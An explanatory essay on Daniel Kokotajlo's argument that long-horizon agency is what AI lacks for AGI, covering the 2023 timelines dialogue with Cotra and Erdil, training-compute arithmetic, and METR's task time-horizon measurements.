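# Long-horizon agency as the missing piece: Daniel Kokotajlo's view of what stands between AI and AGI

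## What does Kokotajlo mean by long-horizon agency, and why did he expect AI to acquire it soon?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, thinks that what AI systems have mainly lacked on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability to work on their own towards a goal for a long time. AGI here means AI that can do virtually all cognitive work at least as well as human professionals. A chatbot may answer a hard question in a minute and know more than any one professional, but an employer who gives it a three-week project still gets little back unless somebody divides the project up, checks each piece and decides what comes next. Kokotajlo expected training methods much like those already in use to close this gap within years.

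Kokotajlo was working on a capabilities team at OpenAI when he argued for much of this in 2023. He later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of how superintelligence might arrive by the end of the decade. In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from November 2023, three forecasters argued over how soon AI would become "a really big deal": Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra (then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy) and Ege Erdil (then at the research group Epoch).

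A timeline is an estimate of when a milestone will arrive. Forecasters usually summarize it by its median, the date by which they give the milestone a 50% chance of arriving. For AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, Kokotajlo's median was four years away, compared with 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. The moderator, Oliver Habryka, wanted to know the cruxes, the beliefs that would change someone's conclusion if they changed. Kokotajlo began by saying that he and Cotra differed on how much weight to put on comparisons with the human brain and on how much training on long tasks an AI would need.

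### Agency skills

Kokotajlo gave his clearest definition in early 2025, more than a year after the dialogue, in the comments on the LessWrong post *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* He described "agency skills" as skills "useful for operating autonomously for long periods in pursuit of goals". His examples included planning, noticing when one is stuck, and in-context learning, which means learning something new from material the model is given, without further training.

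Kokotajlo was replying to another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, who had listed four things AI seemed persistently bad at. He attributed two of them, unreliability and the failure to get much further on a problem by spending more time on it, to missing agency skills. With less confidence, he added AI's lack of real innovation. He reasoned that new ideas take sustained intellectual work, which a system can't do if it can't keep itself going. He began to explain the fourth weakness, poor results on problems that fit no familiar template, in the same way, but stopped mid-sentence and gave a simpler reason. Models had had less training on such problems, and people are also better at what they have done a lot.

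In the same thread, Kokotajlo read the tests as showing that the best public models of the time were about as good as professional coders on tasks that take about an hour. Given a job that would take an employee three hours, he said, they would burn through computing power, submit a lot of buggy code and generally make a mess, like someone eager but incompetent.

The definition identifies the skills by their purpose, which makes it very broad. Many people would count in-context learning as a separate ability from planning or persistence. If every cause of failure on long tasks counts as a missing agency skill, then it is true by definition that AI fails at long tasks because it lacks agency skills. The claim becomes substantive with the further idea that these skills are general, so that a system can carry them over from short tasks to much longer ones. Rodriguez, summarising an interview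 with Kokotajlo that she recorded for the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025, lists among the reasons for his forecast that AIs would eventually develop the planning and adaptation skills to go from hour-long tasks to year-long ones. That could turn out false, because an AI might plan well within an hour's work and still fail to do so over a month.

Parts of this view appeared earlier in *P₂B*, a 2021 post whose title stands for "Plan to P₂B Better". In it, Kokotajlo and Ramana Kumar defined planning as using a model of the world to predict the consequences of possible actions, and then taking the actions with good predicted consequences. Their definition included rules of thumb that approximate this procedure, as well as carrying out the plan. Their main thesis was that most good plans include steps towards making better plans, whatever the final goal. This definition of planning doesn't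 require a long stretch of time, and a chess program choosing a single move arguably meets it. The emphasis on long periods was therefore new in 2025.

The post belongs to a series, *Agency* (Kokotajlo, 2021), which he put aside because other people were writing similar things. A later instalment, *Why agents are powerful* (Kokotajlo, 2022), discusses why agent-like systems might emerge from training that nobody designed to produce them. If they can, a company that deliberately trains agents should find it easier to produce them.

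His scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, also from 2021, places the start of the age of the AI assistant at roughly the beginning of 2026. Kokotajlo later explained that he had expected useful assistants to become widespread only a year or two before superintelligence. He reasoned that a company whose assistant had been popular and working for two years should be able to build a version that dramatically speeds up its own research. Agency matters so much in his forecasts because he expects AI that can carry out research projects to help remove whatever other deficiencies remain.

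### Why long tasks looked expensive to learn

The view Kokotajlo argued against in 2023 goes back to Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, which used the human brain and evolution as reference points to estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI. The report relied partly on the horizon length hypothesis, the idea that training an AI to do a task takes more computing power when the task's feedback loop is longer.

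Cotra and colleagues illustrate it with two tasks. Someone balancing a broom on one end learns in less than a second whether their last hand movement was good, while someone running a company may wait months or a year to learn whether a decision was right. An hour of balancing the broom therefore gives more than 3,600 corrections, but a year of running a company with monthly results gives only twelve. If a learner needs roughly the same number of corrections for both tasks, it needs far more experience to become good at running companies.

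In Richard Ngo's related t-AGI framework, where t stands for a length of time, AI becomes generally intelligent over short time horizons first and gradually over longer ones.

For the cost of training, the hypothesis comes down to a product:

training compute ≈ c × N × H

Here c is the computing power the model uses per second of experience, N is the number of training datapoints, and H is the horizon, the average length of a datapoint in seconds. These are seconds of the model's own activity, so a fast model can get through them in less clock time. As Kokotajlo recalled the 2020 report, Cotra had divided the possibilities into short, medium and long horizons and put most of her probability on medium and long. A medium horizon averaged roughly 10⁴ to 10⁶ seconds per datapoint, or about three hours to twelve days. With many trillions of datapoints, H greatly affects the total.

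Cotra told Kokotajlo that training might have to include long tasks, mostly to teach the model to learn very new things efficiently. A model trained only to predict what comes immediately next might never acquire that skill.

### A little long training on top of a lot of short training

Kokotajlo accepted the general framework but disputed the value of H. He argued that most of the training could use short horizons. Developers would first train a model on next-moment prediction, as they already did with language models, and then add a "cherry on top" of long tasks, perhaps with a few years of tinkering to make the combination work. The model would gain knowledge, language and code from the short-horizon training, so the long tasks would only need to teach it to string together things it could mostly do already.

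As an illustration, he claimed that given 100 trillion datapoints of short training, 100 million tasks of a million seconds each would probably be enough, and possibly fewer. He did not multiply the figures out, but doing so makes the point of the proposal clearer. If a short datapoint lasts one second, 100 trillion of them come to 10¹⁴ seconds of experience, or about three million years. A million seconds is roughly twelve days, and 100 million tasks of that length also come to 10¹⁴ seconds. Adding the long tasks therefore only doubles the total experience. Since they are about one datapoint in a million, the average horizon is still only about two seconds.

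If all 100 trillion datapoints had to be a million seconds long, the total would be 10²⁰ seconds, and training would take a million times as much computing power as the short training. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in 2025 that the computing power AI companies use for training was growing about threefold a year. At that rate, a millionfold increase would take more than twelve years, and longer if growth slows. So a disagreement about the mixture of tasks can by itself move a forecast by a decade.

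Kokotajlo asserted that 100 million long tasks would be enough, rather than deriving the number, and pointed to some of his other writing for intuitions. The result is very sensitive to this number. With ten billion long tasks, the long part alone would take a hundred times as much compute as the short part, which would add about four years at threefold annual growth. The calculation shows that long-horizon training is feasible if, and only if, skills carry over well from short tasks. Even if the horizon length hypothesis is correct about each individual long task, training AGI need not take a huge amount of compute, provided that the model needs few such tasks.

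In the comments under the dialogue, Kokotajlo offered chatbots as a precedent. He pointed out that base models, which have only learned to predict text, do not make good assistants without modification. Companies had used tinkering and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its further training, to turn them into chatbots that a hundred million people used every day. He suggested that the same approach could produce agents.

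I would not be the first to find this precedent suggestive but incomplete.

Answering a chatbot user's question is a short task, since a rater can judge the answer in about a minute. The history of chatbots shows that a modest amount of extra training can redirect abilities a model already has, but staying on course for twelve days may not be one of those abilities.

Kokotajlo also suggested in the dialogue that the long tasks to train on might come from customers using the product. He offered Cotra and colleagues a scenario in which a company fine-tunes a large model to be a general-purpose agent in 2024, and customers give it all sorts of jobs. By late 2025 the company is training it continually on its successes and failures at those jobs, and the set of tasks it can do reliably grows over a few months without levelling off. He later called the scenario a thought experiment and said it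 was slightly faster than his median expectation.

### Newman's objection

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes about AI, doubted in the comments that any of this would happen so fast. He thought the workarounds developers were trying in 2023 were too rigid for a week-long project in a messy real situation. Some programs fetched stored notes for a model as a substitute for long-term memory, and others, such as AutoGPT, ran a model in a loop so that it could keep setting its own next step. Newman was also unimpressed by GPT-4's skill at coding, which he compared to a robot that chisels decently but is not about to match human sculptors.

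Kokotajlo agreed that there would be no AGI without progress on long-term memory and on iterative, exploratory work. But he saw significant progress on both already and expected more within one to three years, partly because what Newman regarded as hacks might work well enough after some tinkering. He said he would admit to having been "totally wrong about something" if four years passed without such progress, a period that ends in November 2027.

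Erdil had suggested that the systems of 2030 might still lose coherence over long chains of thought and fail to debug complicated code. Kokotajlo argued that the models of 2023 had both problems because nobody had trained them for these tasks. He asked what theory would explain why everything the AI companies tried before 2030 would fail to fix these problems.

Newman responded that language models had improved so quickly in large part because developers had huge amounts of text to train them on. Developers have no comparable amount of data for chains of thought that run for days or weeks, or for complex debugging. He expected companies to solve this problem eventually, but they would first have to find new techniques, refine them, scale them up and turn them into products, and four years seemed too short for that. He also suspected that debugging complex code takes so many kinds of reasoning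 that a system might have to be an AGI to do it well. He doubted that companies would succeed by 2027, but would not confidently rule out success by 2030.

This objection applies to the weakest part of the "cherry on top" idea. A hundred million twelve-day tasks would take little computing power compared with the rest of the training, but somebody still has to devise the tasks and find a way to score the results.

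By early 2025 Kokotajlo could point to OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, as a big leap towards agency. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning on chains of thought the models produce themselves, so they don't need a library of human examples. This method is an example of Newman's new technique, and it helps explain why Kokotajlo expected fast progress. It works most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming, but a week of exploratory work often has no answer that a computer can check.

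The two men also looked for a prediction on which they would disagree. Newman proposed asking how long real jobs could get before an AI coding assistant could no longer complete 80% of them independently. He measured a job's length by the time it would take a reasonably skilled engineer who already knew the project. He preferred this to asking how long one could usefully leave the assistant alone, because it was less ambiguous. He would have liked to test long-term memory and exploratory work more directly, but he did not know how to construct such a test.

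## How much of the forecasters' disagreement in 2023 did it explain?

Before the three-hour dialogue by Cotra and colleagues, each forecaster drew a probability distribution for the question about remote jobs. The medians of four, 13 and 40 years come from these distributions. For that question, a job counts as soon as an AI could take it over, even if no employer has made the switch.

The three forecasters had also predicted when humanity or its descendants would use a thousand times as much energy as in 2023. Erdil's median was 2177. They soon put this question aside because it was the one most affected by Erdil's distrust of arguments with wild conclusions.

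### What separated Kokotajlo and Cotra

Kokotajlo started by naming two disagreements with Cotra, one over the human brain and one over long-horizon training. They led him to expect AGI to need a few orders of magnitude less training compute than she did. Cotra answered that she now agreed with him on both. She regarded language models trained on short horizons, plus tinkering, as the default path. In 2019 and 2020 she had seen this as only one of several possibilities, and others involved much more training in how to learn.

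Her main reason for expecting long-horizon training was that AI would need to learn very new things, and this had also come to matter less to her. She had decided to focus on forecasting when AI could replace machine-learning engineers, because she expected very fast progress after that point. She thought an AI could do that job without being so good at learning new things. So by November 2023, the horizon length hypothesis could explain little of the nine-year gap between their medians.

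Cotra still thought that models were bad at in-context learning. GPT-3 had impressed people by translating a sentence after being shown a few English sentences with their French translations, but she pointed out that it had already learned both languages and had only picked up from the examples which task to do. GPT-4 was a lot better, since one could teach it a new party game, but it remained well below human level. She did not think the weakness would prevent transformative AI, because a model could rely on what it had learned in training and write down lessons in an external memory. But she thought such workarounds would take bigger models and more labour than Kokotajlo expected.

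Cotra made a similar argument about robustness, the ability to avoid going badly wrong on strange or hostile inputs. She said that five or ten years earlier, vision systems had seemed good enough for self-driving cars except in rare situations, but the cars needed bigger systems and a lot more tinkering before they started to become viable. Kokotajlo replied that a large society of AI agents can tolerate errors if it notices them and recovers from enough of them to keep making progress. Cotra agreed, and said they were really discussing whether this would take four years or longer.

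These disagreements were largely about agency as Kokotajlo defined it in 2025, which includes in-context learning and noticing when one is stuck, but mostly not about agency in the narrower sense of planning and persistence. Either way, Cotra expected AI to get past the obstacles and disagreed with Kokotajlo about how long it would take.

Another part of the gap had little to do with agency. Products built on language models arrived about two years later than Cotra had expected, and she took this as evidence that making things work is slow and painful. She expected regulation and companies' worries about publicity to add to the delay, whereas Kokotajlo assumed that governments and companies would slow things down by no more than a year. He admitted he was wrong to expect at least one company to take the fastest route to AGI "with gusto". But he thought this mistake changed the timeline by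 only a few years, and that AI companies would use AI engineers internally much sooner than the general economy would.

Kokotajlo and Cotra came closest to a concrete disagreement over how far GPT-4 was from an AI that could work remotely as an OpenAI engineer while thinking ten times as fast. Cotra thought getting there might well take ten years and 10,000 times more training compute, which Kokotajlo did not believe. Her reasons were that a 10,000-fold increase was less than two full generations of GPT models, and that since 2020 she had consistently been wrong about how well impressive lab results would translate into economic value. Kokotajlo thought such an engineer would speed up OpenAI's research roughly tenfold, but Cotra expected that only after companies had rearranged their work around the new systems.

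The supply of computing power turned these modest differences into large ones. In 2023 companies could still increase training compute quickly by spending more on available chips. Cotra expected a single training run to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. Growth would then slow because it would depend on building more data centres and chip factories. If AGI needed slightly more compute than companies could reach before that slowdown, it might arrive many years later than if it needed slightly less. Cotra put the chance of AGI before the slowdown at about 25%, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not.

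Cotra found a difference between 25% and 50% hard to argue about, and called it "literally one bit of evidence" that one of them saw and the other did not. It is actually about 1.6 bits, because the odds triple from 1:3 to 1:1, but people can still easily differ by that much without being able to say why. Habryka judged that slow commercialization and the limits on compute probably explained some but not most of the difference between the two timelines. Kokotajlo felt that he and Cotra agreed qualitatively and disagreed quantitatively, and she thought that was basically right.

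### Hofstadter's law

Cotra also felt that Kokotajlo's timetable left little room for Hofstadter's law, which holds that things always take longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. She argued that when the question is whether something will take more or less than four years, almost any doubt is a reason to say more. Erdil wondered why she did not apply the same reasoning to 20 years. She replied that there are many more examples of whole societies going through big, difficult changes in 20 years than in four.

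Erdil thought the complaint about Kokotajlo's timetable also applied to Cotra's. Kokotajlo then asked whether to apply the law by multiplying a forecast or by adding something like three years to it. Erdil said he would multiply unless he had a strong reason specific to the field not to. The choice matters a lot here, because multiplying Kokotajlo's four years by about three gives Cotra's median, and multiplying hers by about three gives Erdil's. None of them said they had arrived at their numbers this way, though.

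Kokotajlo answered that the law describes the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their plans will take. It therefore applies to forecasting by imagining a series of steps, but not to extrapolating a trend. People don't halve the slope of Moore's law, the exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to allow for surprises. His earliest scenarios did resemble plans, and he said he had corrected for that. He could easily see AGI arriving in 2025, two years away, so he doubled the wait and got 2027. His later scenarios rested more on trends, and he found it very implausible that he should add 15 years to his median.

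The distinction is sound for trends in computing power or test scores, but no graph showed the share of remote jobs that AI could replace. Somebody has to judge which point on the available graphs is high enough for that, and the judgement can miss a necessary step, just as a plan can. In the comments, Kokotajlo described the longer scenarios as extending the lines and then trying to picture what absurdly high values would mean for fuzzier things that nobody was measuring yet. In 2023, nobody was measuring AI's ability to work alone for weeks, so a trend line could not settle how soon it would come.

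### Erdil's doubts

In Erdil's median world, companies scale their training runs to between 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ arithmetic operations over five to ten years, then run into supply limits. AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years, and a single AI lab might take in around $30 billion a year within ten. The AI industry would then look like the tech industry of 2023, valuable but "not economically transformative".

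Kokotajlo asked what would go wrong if someone gave the AI systems of 2030 the work of an OpenAI engineer. Erdil answered that the systems would lose coherence, debug poorly, and have poor intuitions about which research directions are promising. Kokotajlo later argued with Newman about the first two problems. Losing coherence is a failure of agency in Kokotajlo's sense, and debugging at least requires some persistence. Poor research judgement is a different weakness, since a researcher can work steadily for months on a bad idea. Kokotajlo replied to Erdil that all these deficiencies would diminish rapidly, and that an AI without research judgement could still speed things up by doing the engineering.

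Erdil's forecast depended on whether an approach like Tom Davidson's was right, not on these examples. Davidson's model extends Cotra's compute-based approach to include AI speeding up its own development. Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think something like it had captured all or most of the relevant considerations. If he were sure of that, he said, he would more or less agree with Cotra about remote jobs. If the approach was wrong in an important way, he saw no other clear path to AGI and defaulted to much longer waits. Overall, he gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175.

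He thought it quite plausible that everybody was missing something important, even if any specific thing they could name was unlikely to be it. His example was the evolution anchor in Cotra's 2020 report, which estimates how much computation evolution needed to produce humans. He had considered it a solid upper bound until he noticed that it did not account for a selection effect, because people exist to make the estimate only where evolution has succeeded. He later concluded that the correction was inconsequential, but he had missed it when he first considered the argument.

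Cotra thought the record favoured forecasts based on compute. She said that anyone who had come close to predicting when AI would start to get interesting had used it, and that the roboticist Hans Moravec was "looking super good right now". Erdil said he had heard second-hand that Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain around 2010. If it happened around 2037 instead, the wait would be about twice as long as Moravec had forecast.

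Kokotajlo pressed Erdil on why a boring process of engineering should take 30 years after 2030, rather than three or 300. Erdil could rule out 300 because hardware progress and economic growth over that time would make an enormous amount of computing power available. Otherwise, his forecast was essentially the betting odds he would accept, based on intuition. This makes it hard to argue against. It also means that agency cannot explain most of his disagreement with the other two, since solving any one named problem would leave the unnamed ones unsolved.

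### The six-stage scenario

Towards the end, Kokotajlo proposed a more direct way to find the disagreement. He laid out a scenario that included his thought experiment about agents that learn from customers' jobs and ended with superintelligent AGI in late 2026. He then asked how much each stage would raise everyone's subjective probability of AGI by 2027.

| Stage | What has happened | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
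|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet (November 2023) | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 (early 2024) | A model better than GPT-4 can also use a screen, mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2 (autumn 2024) | Its developer trains it as a general-purpose agent that can work in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3 (early 2025) | A bigger model plays board games and some video games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
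| 4 (autumn 2025) | Agents learn continually from customers' jobs, and millions of people treat them as coworkers | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5 (early 2026) | The next version does nearly all the AI research at its developer | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6 (autumn 2026) | Superintelligent AGI exists | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Percentages make these changes hard to compare, because someone at 90% has much less room to move up than someone at 15%. Odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, make the comparison easier. At stage 4, when reliable, long-running agents arrive, Kokotajlo goes from 70% to 90%, which moves his odds from 7:3 to 9:1 and multiplies them by about 3.9. The same stage multiplies Cotra's odds by 3.0 and Erdil's by 2.4. At stage 5 the factors are about 2.1 for Kokotajlo, 2.2 for Cotra and 44 for Erdil.

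If Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil had disagreed mainly about how soon AI would become a capable agent, their forecasts should have moved closer together once it did. Kokotajlo's and Cotra's do so slightly, with his odds going from four times hers at the start to three times hers after stage 4. But his odds are about 16 times Erdil's at the start and 21 times Erdil's after stage 4, so the two men would have remained about as far apart even in a world where millions of people work alongside AI agents.

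The participants gave these rough numbers quickly, and both Cotra and Erdil found the stages too vague to answer with confidence. Stage 4 also includes things other than agency, such as continual learning and claims that AI has roughly doubled the productivity of researchers at the leading labs. By then the deadline is so close that someone could be very impressed by the agents and still expect AGI in 2030.

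Erdil's factor of 44 comes largely from how he read one sentence. Kokotajlo had written that the AI of stage 5 is "basically doing all the work by itself". Erdil took this to mean running an entire AI lab, which he could hardly imagine without AGI. Cotra thought it meant that AIs did the research while humans managed them, and she was surprised to see Erdil at 95%. He replied that on her reading he would be far below 95%, and might raise his estimate from stage 4 only slightly or not at all.

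That reply is more informative than the original number. An AI that does nearly all of a lab's research must be able to plan, debug and keep working for long periods, yet Erdil would not have treated such an AI as strong evidence that AGI was about to arrive.

### Transfer as the rival crux

Erdil doubted that an AI's competence at one kind of work would transfer to very different kinds. Cotra's standard for strong transfer was "savannah-to-boardroom", as in humans, who evolved to hunt antelope but can build rockets and run companies with the same sort of brain. She said language models had generalized further than sceptics expected in 2020, but nowhere near that far.

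She proposed a test in which developers train an AI to pick up unfamiliar video games, using only platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels. They then give it a first-person shooter, a type of game it has never seen, and check whether it gets decent after the equivalent of an hour of messing around. Erdil said if he saw an AI do this in 2025, he would probably move substantially towards her view. The games at stage 3 of the scenario had impressed him much less, because he assumed they were mostly similar to what the model had seen before.

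To Habryka's surprise, Cotra leaned towards thinking that such transfer would not arrive even within the next decade. She expected AI to accelerate AI research without it. Because developers would have trained them specifically on coding, the first systems to replace AI engineers would have instincts for it, much as grizzly bears have instincts for catching salmon. But she thought such specialised systems might leave many awkward gaps, which made Erdil's world plausible to her. She gave a 15% chance to his median world or something slower.

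In the final summary that Cotra and colleagues all endorsed, weak transfer is one of Erdil's main reasons for thinking that AI will not speed up the economy and AI development much. For Cotra, it is a hindrance in several small ways, and seeing extreme transfer would give her timelines like Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo also pictured specialised systems that transfer poorly, but he expected them to accelerate research fairly quickly anyway, so extreme transfer was not a crux for him. In his introduction to the published dialogue, Habryka writes that better transfer would shorten everyone's timelines, which fits Kokotajlo's position less well than the summary does.

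An AI could have either agency or transfer without the other. It might work for weeks on software but fail at any other job, or learn a new game in an hour but lose track of a long project. Yet Kokotajlo's training argument relies on one form of transfer, from short tasks to long ones. It doesn't require transfer as broad as that from life on the savannah to running a company, because he expected AI systems doing research, however specialized, to help remove the remaining deficiencies. Agency in his broad sense accounts for a good part of his remaining disagreement with Cotra, but much less of his disagreement with Erdil, who doubted both that agents would generalize and that anyone had a complete list of what was missing.

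## How long are the tasks that AI agents can complete, and does that show agency?

In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a graph of the length of tasks AI can complete on its own, which is close to what the three forecasters had lacked. The trend is steep, and it is the best evidence so far that AI is gaining the kind of agency Kokotajlo had in mind. The strength of that evidence depends on the tasks METR chose.

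### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure how long a task takes, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI agent (a model plus software that lets it use tools) then attempts the same task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

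Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with task length on a logarithmic scale, which amounts to this formula:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as t grows. When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/b). That is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1, and about a tenth if b is 0.6.

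The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also tries to exclude long tasks that are made up of short ones, so it would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. These tasks require some of the agency skills Kokotajlo describes, such as noticing that one is stuck.

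### What the measurements show

Using its original 170 tasks, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, had a time horizon of just under an hour. It also found that the leading models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1, which has 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 days on the new ones, because the estimates for GPT-4 fell and those for recent models rose (GPT-5's by 55%). The trend therefore depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes.

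The table gives some of the estimates from version 1.1. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which she wrote after joining METR.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
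| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally. The suite has few very long tasks, and the best models can already do most of them. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

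METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

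METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimate of any single horizon. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, although some of these times come from a few attempts or a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included that uncertainty throughout the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

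Doublings also don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started at the bottom of that flat stretch, so some of the apparent speed of progress in 2023 and 2024 probably reflects how little harder the longer tasks were. The flat stretch doesn't explain the rise from one hour to 12, which took about a year.

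### Why half the time is not good enough

An employer who hands over a day's work wants it done nearly every time. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way in 2025 to get from a 50% horizon to stricter standards. Suppose a task is a long series of steps, any of which can sink it, so that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human-equivalent work. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon h is its half-life:

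P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

If the 50% horizon is eight hours, this model gives an 80% horizon of about 2.6 hours and a 99% horizon of seven minutes.

Later data went against the constant rate, and Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the correction in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, which raises t/h to a power k:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)ᵏ)

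This is Ord's original model when k is 1. If k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, with little change over the years. The AI models improved because their failure rate shrank by the same factor at every point in a task.

For an agent with an eight-hour 50% horizon, a k of 0.6 lowers the 80% horizon to about 1.2 hours and the 99% horizon to about 25 seconds. But it raises the agent's chance of completing a 40-hour task to about 16%, compared with 3% under the constant rate. People had a k of about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon would complete that task about 28% of the time.

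The 25-second estimate deserves little weight. METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, and their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20. Ord concluded that horizons at 99% reliability, which much useful work needs, are deeply uncertain.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a failure rate that falls as an agent works. A falling rate therefore doesn't prove agency, although an agent that gradually lost track of its task should fail more often as it goes on. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its estimated horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate thus largely reflects which tasks an agent can do at all, and to a lesser extent how long it can keep going.

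### What a longer horizon might leave out

Kokotajlo was already using METR's tests as evidence when he argued with Ruthenis in early 2025. Ruthenis saw almost no progress in AI's ability to steer itself through a problem. Kokotajlo answered that the world would look the same if progress had been steady. In his hypothetical, GPT-2 was four standard deviations worse than the average person at such things, GPT-3 three, GPT-4 two and o1 one. Nobody would yet have seen an AI do anything truly new, but the next step would reach human level. He thought METR's tests required some agency, though only a little, and scores were rising fast.

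By March 2025 the two men had worked out what they disagreed about. Both thought that AI most needed to improve in "general-purpose long-horizon agency", as Kokotajlo called it. Kokotajlo thought this kind of agency had been improving for years and would continue to, especially as companies trained models by reinforcement learning in many different environments. He expected enough variety to produce general skills that carry over to new jobs.

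Ruthenis expected some carry-over, but only to a "fixed-horizon" agency that might prove brittle. He had once thought that reasoning models would learn a compact method for thinking productively for any length of time. Instead, each model seemed to have a limit, and raising it took a bigger training effort. He expected the same pattern with agents, with each small extension requiring much more computing power.

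The part of this prediction about compute has not held up well so far. A doubling every 131 days multiplies the horizon by about seven each year, while training compute was growing about threefold a year by Kokotajlo's figure. The comparison is crude because it covers all training, and spending on reinforcement learning may have grown much faster than the total. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, cites an estimate by Ord that reinforcement learning would need roughly a million times more compute to produce a gain similar to that between one GPT generation and the next.

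Brittleness is harder to check with METR's graph, because a model with many well-practised routines and a model with one general method could both do well on it. Ruthenis had suggested a better test. He would be impressed by an AI that could solve harder research problems the longer it thought, with hardly any more human attention. Letting one system think for longer would also have to help much more than running many copies in parallel. He excluded mathematics, where a model could generate candidate proofs and check them until one worked.

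Another commenter in the March discussion distinguished two kinds of long project, which is relevant to METR's tasks. In the example, Alice is partway through a project when her employer replaces her with Bob, a smart generalist new to the work. Bob can take over some projects after a short look at her notes, but he is lost on those where Alice has spent months learning how a particular company or piece of software works. The commenter expected AI to manage the first kind, however long, and to struggle with the second "now and forever", because a model has to hold all that knowledge in its context window, the limited stretch of text it can work from at once. People take in such details more slowly than models over a few minutes, but they keep getting better for months.

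Ruthenis thought this was close to his own worry and added that a worker on a project of the first kind still has to judge what to write down for Bob and what to throw away. Someone else replied that projects of the first kind might be enough to speed up AI research significantly.

METR's tasks are mostly of the first kind by design. They are self-contained, and the people METR times start without prior context. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, which may be much less than what someone who knows the project could do. So the rise in horizons is what both this commenter and Kokotajlo expected, and it doesn't show which of them is right.

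Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, makes a similar complaint about learning on the job. He describes a biologist who had to judge whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that image classification was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses the point, because a job involves a hundred such small judgements that differ between labs and from day to day, and no employer will build a training programme for each. He also asks why companies pay to teach models to use Excel and web browsers if those models will soon learn for themselves. He guessed that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years.

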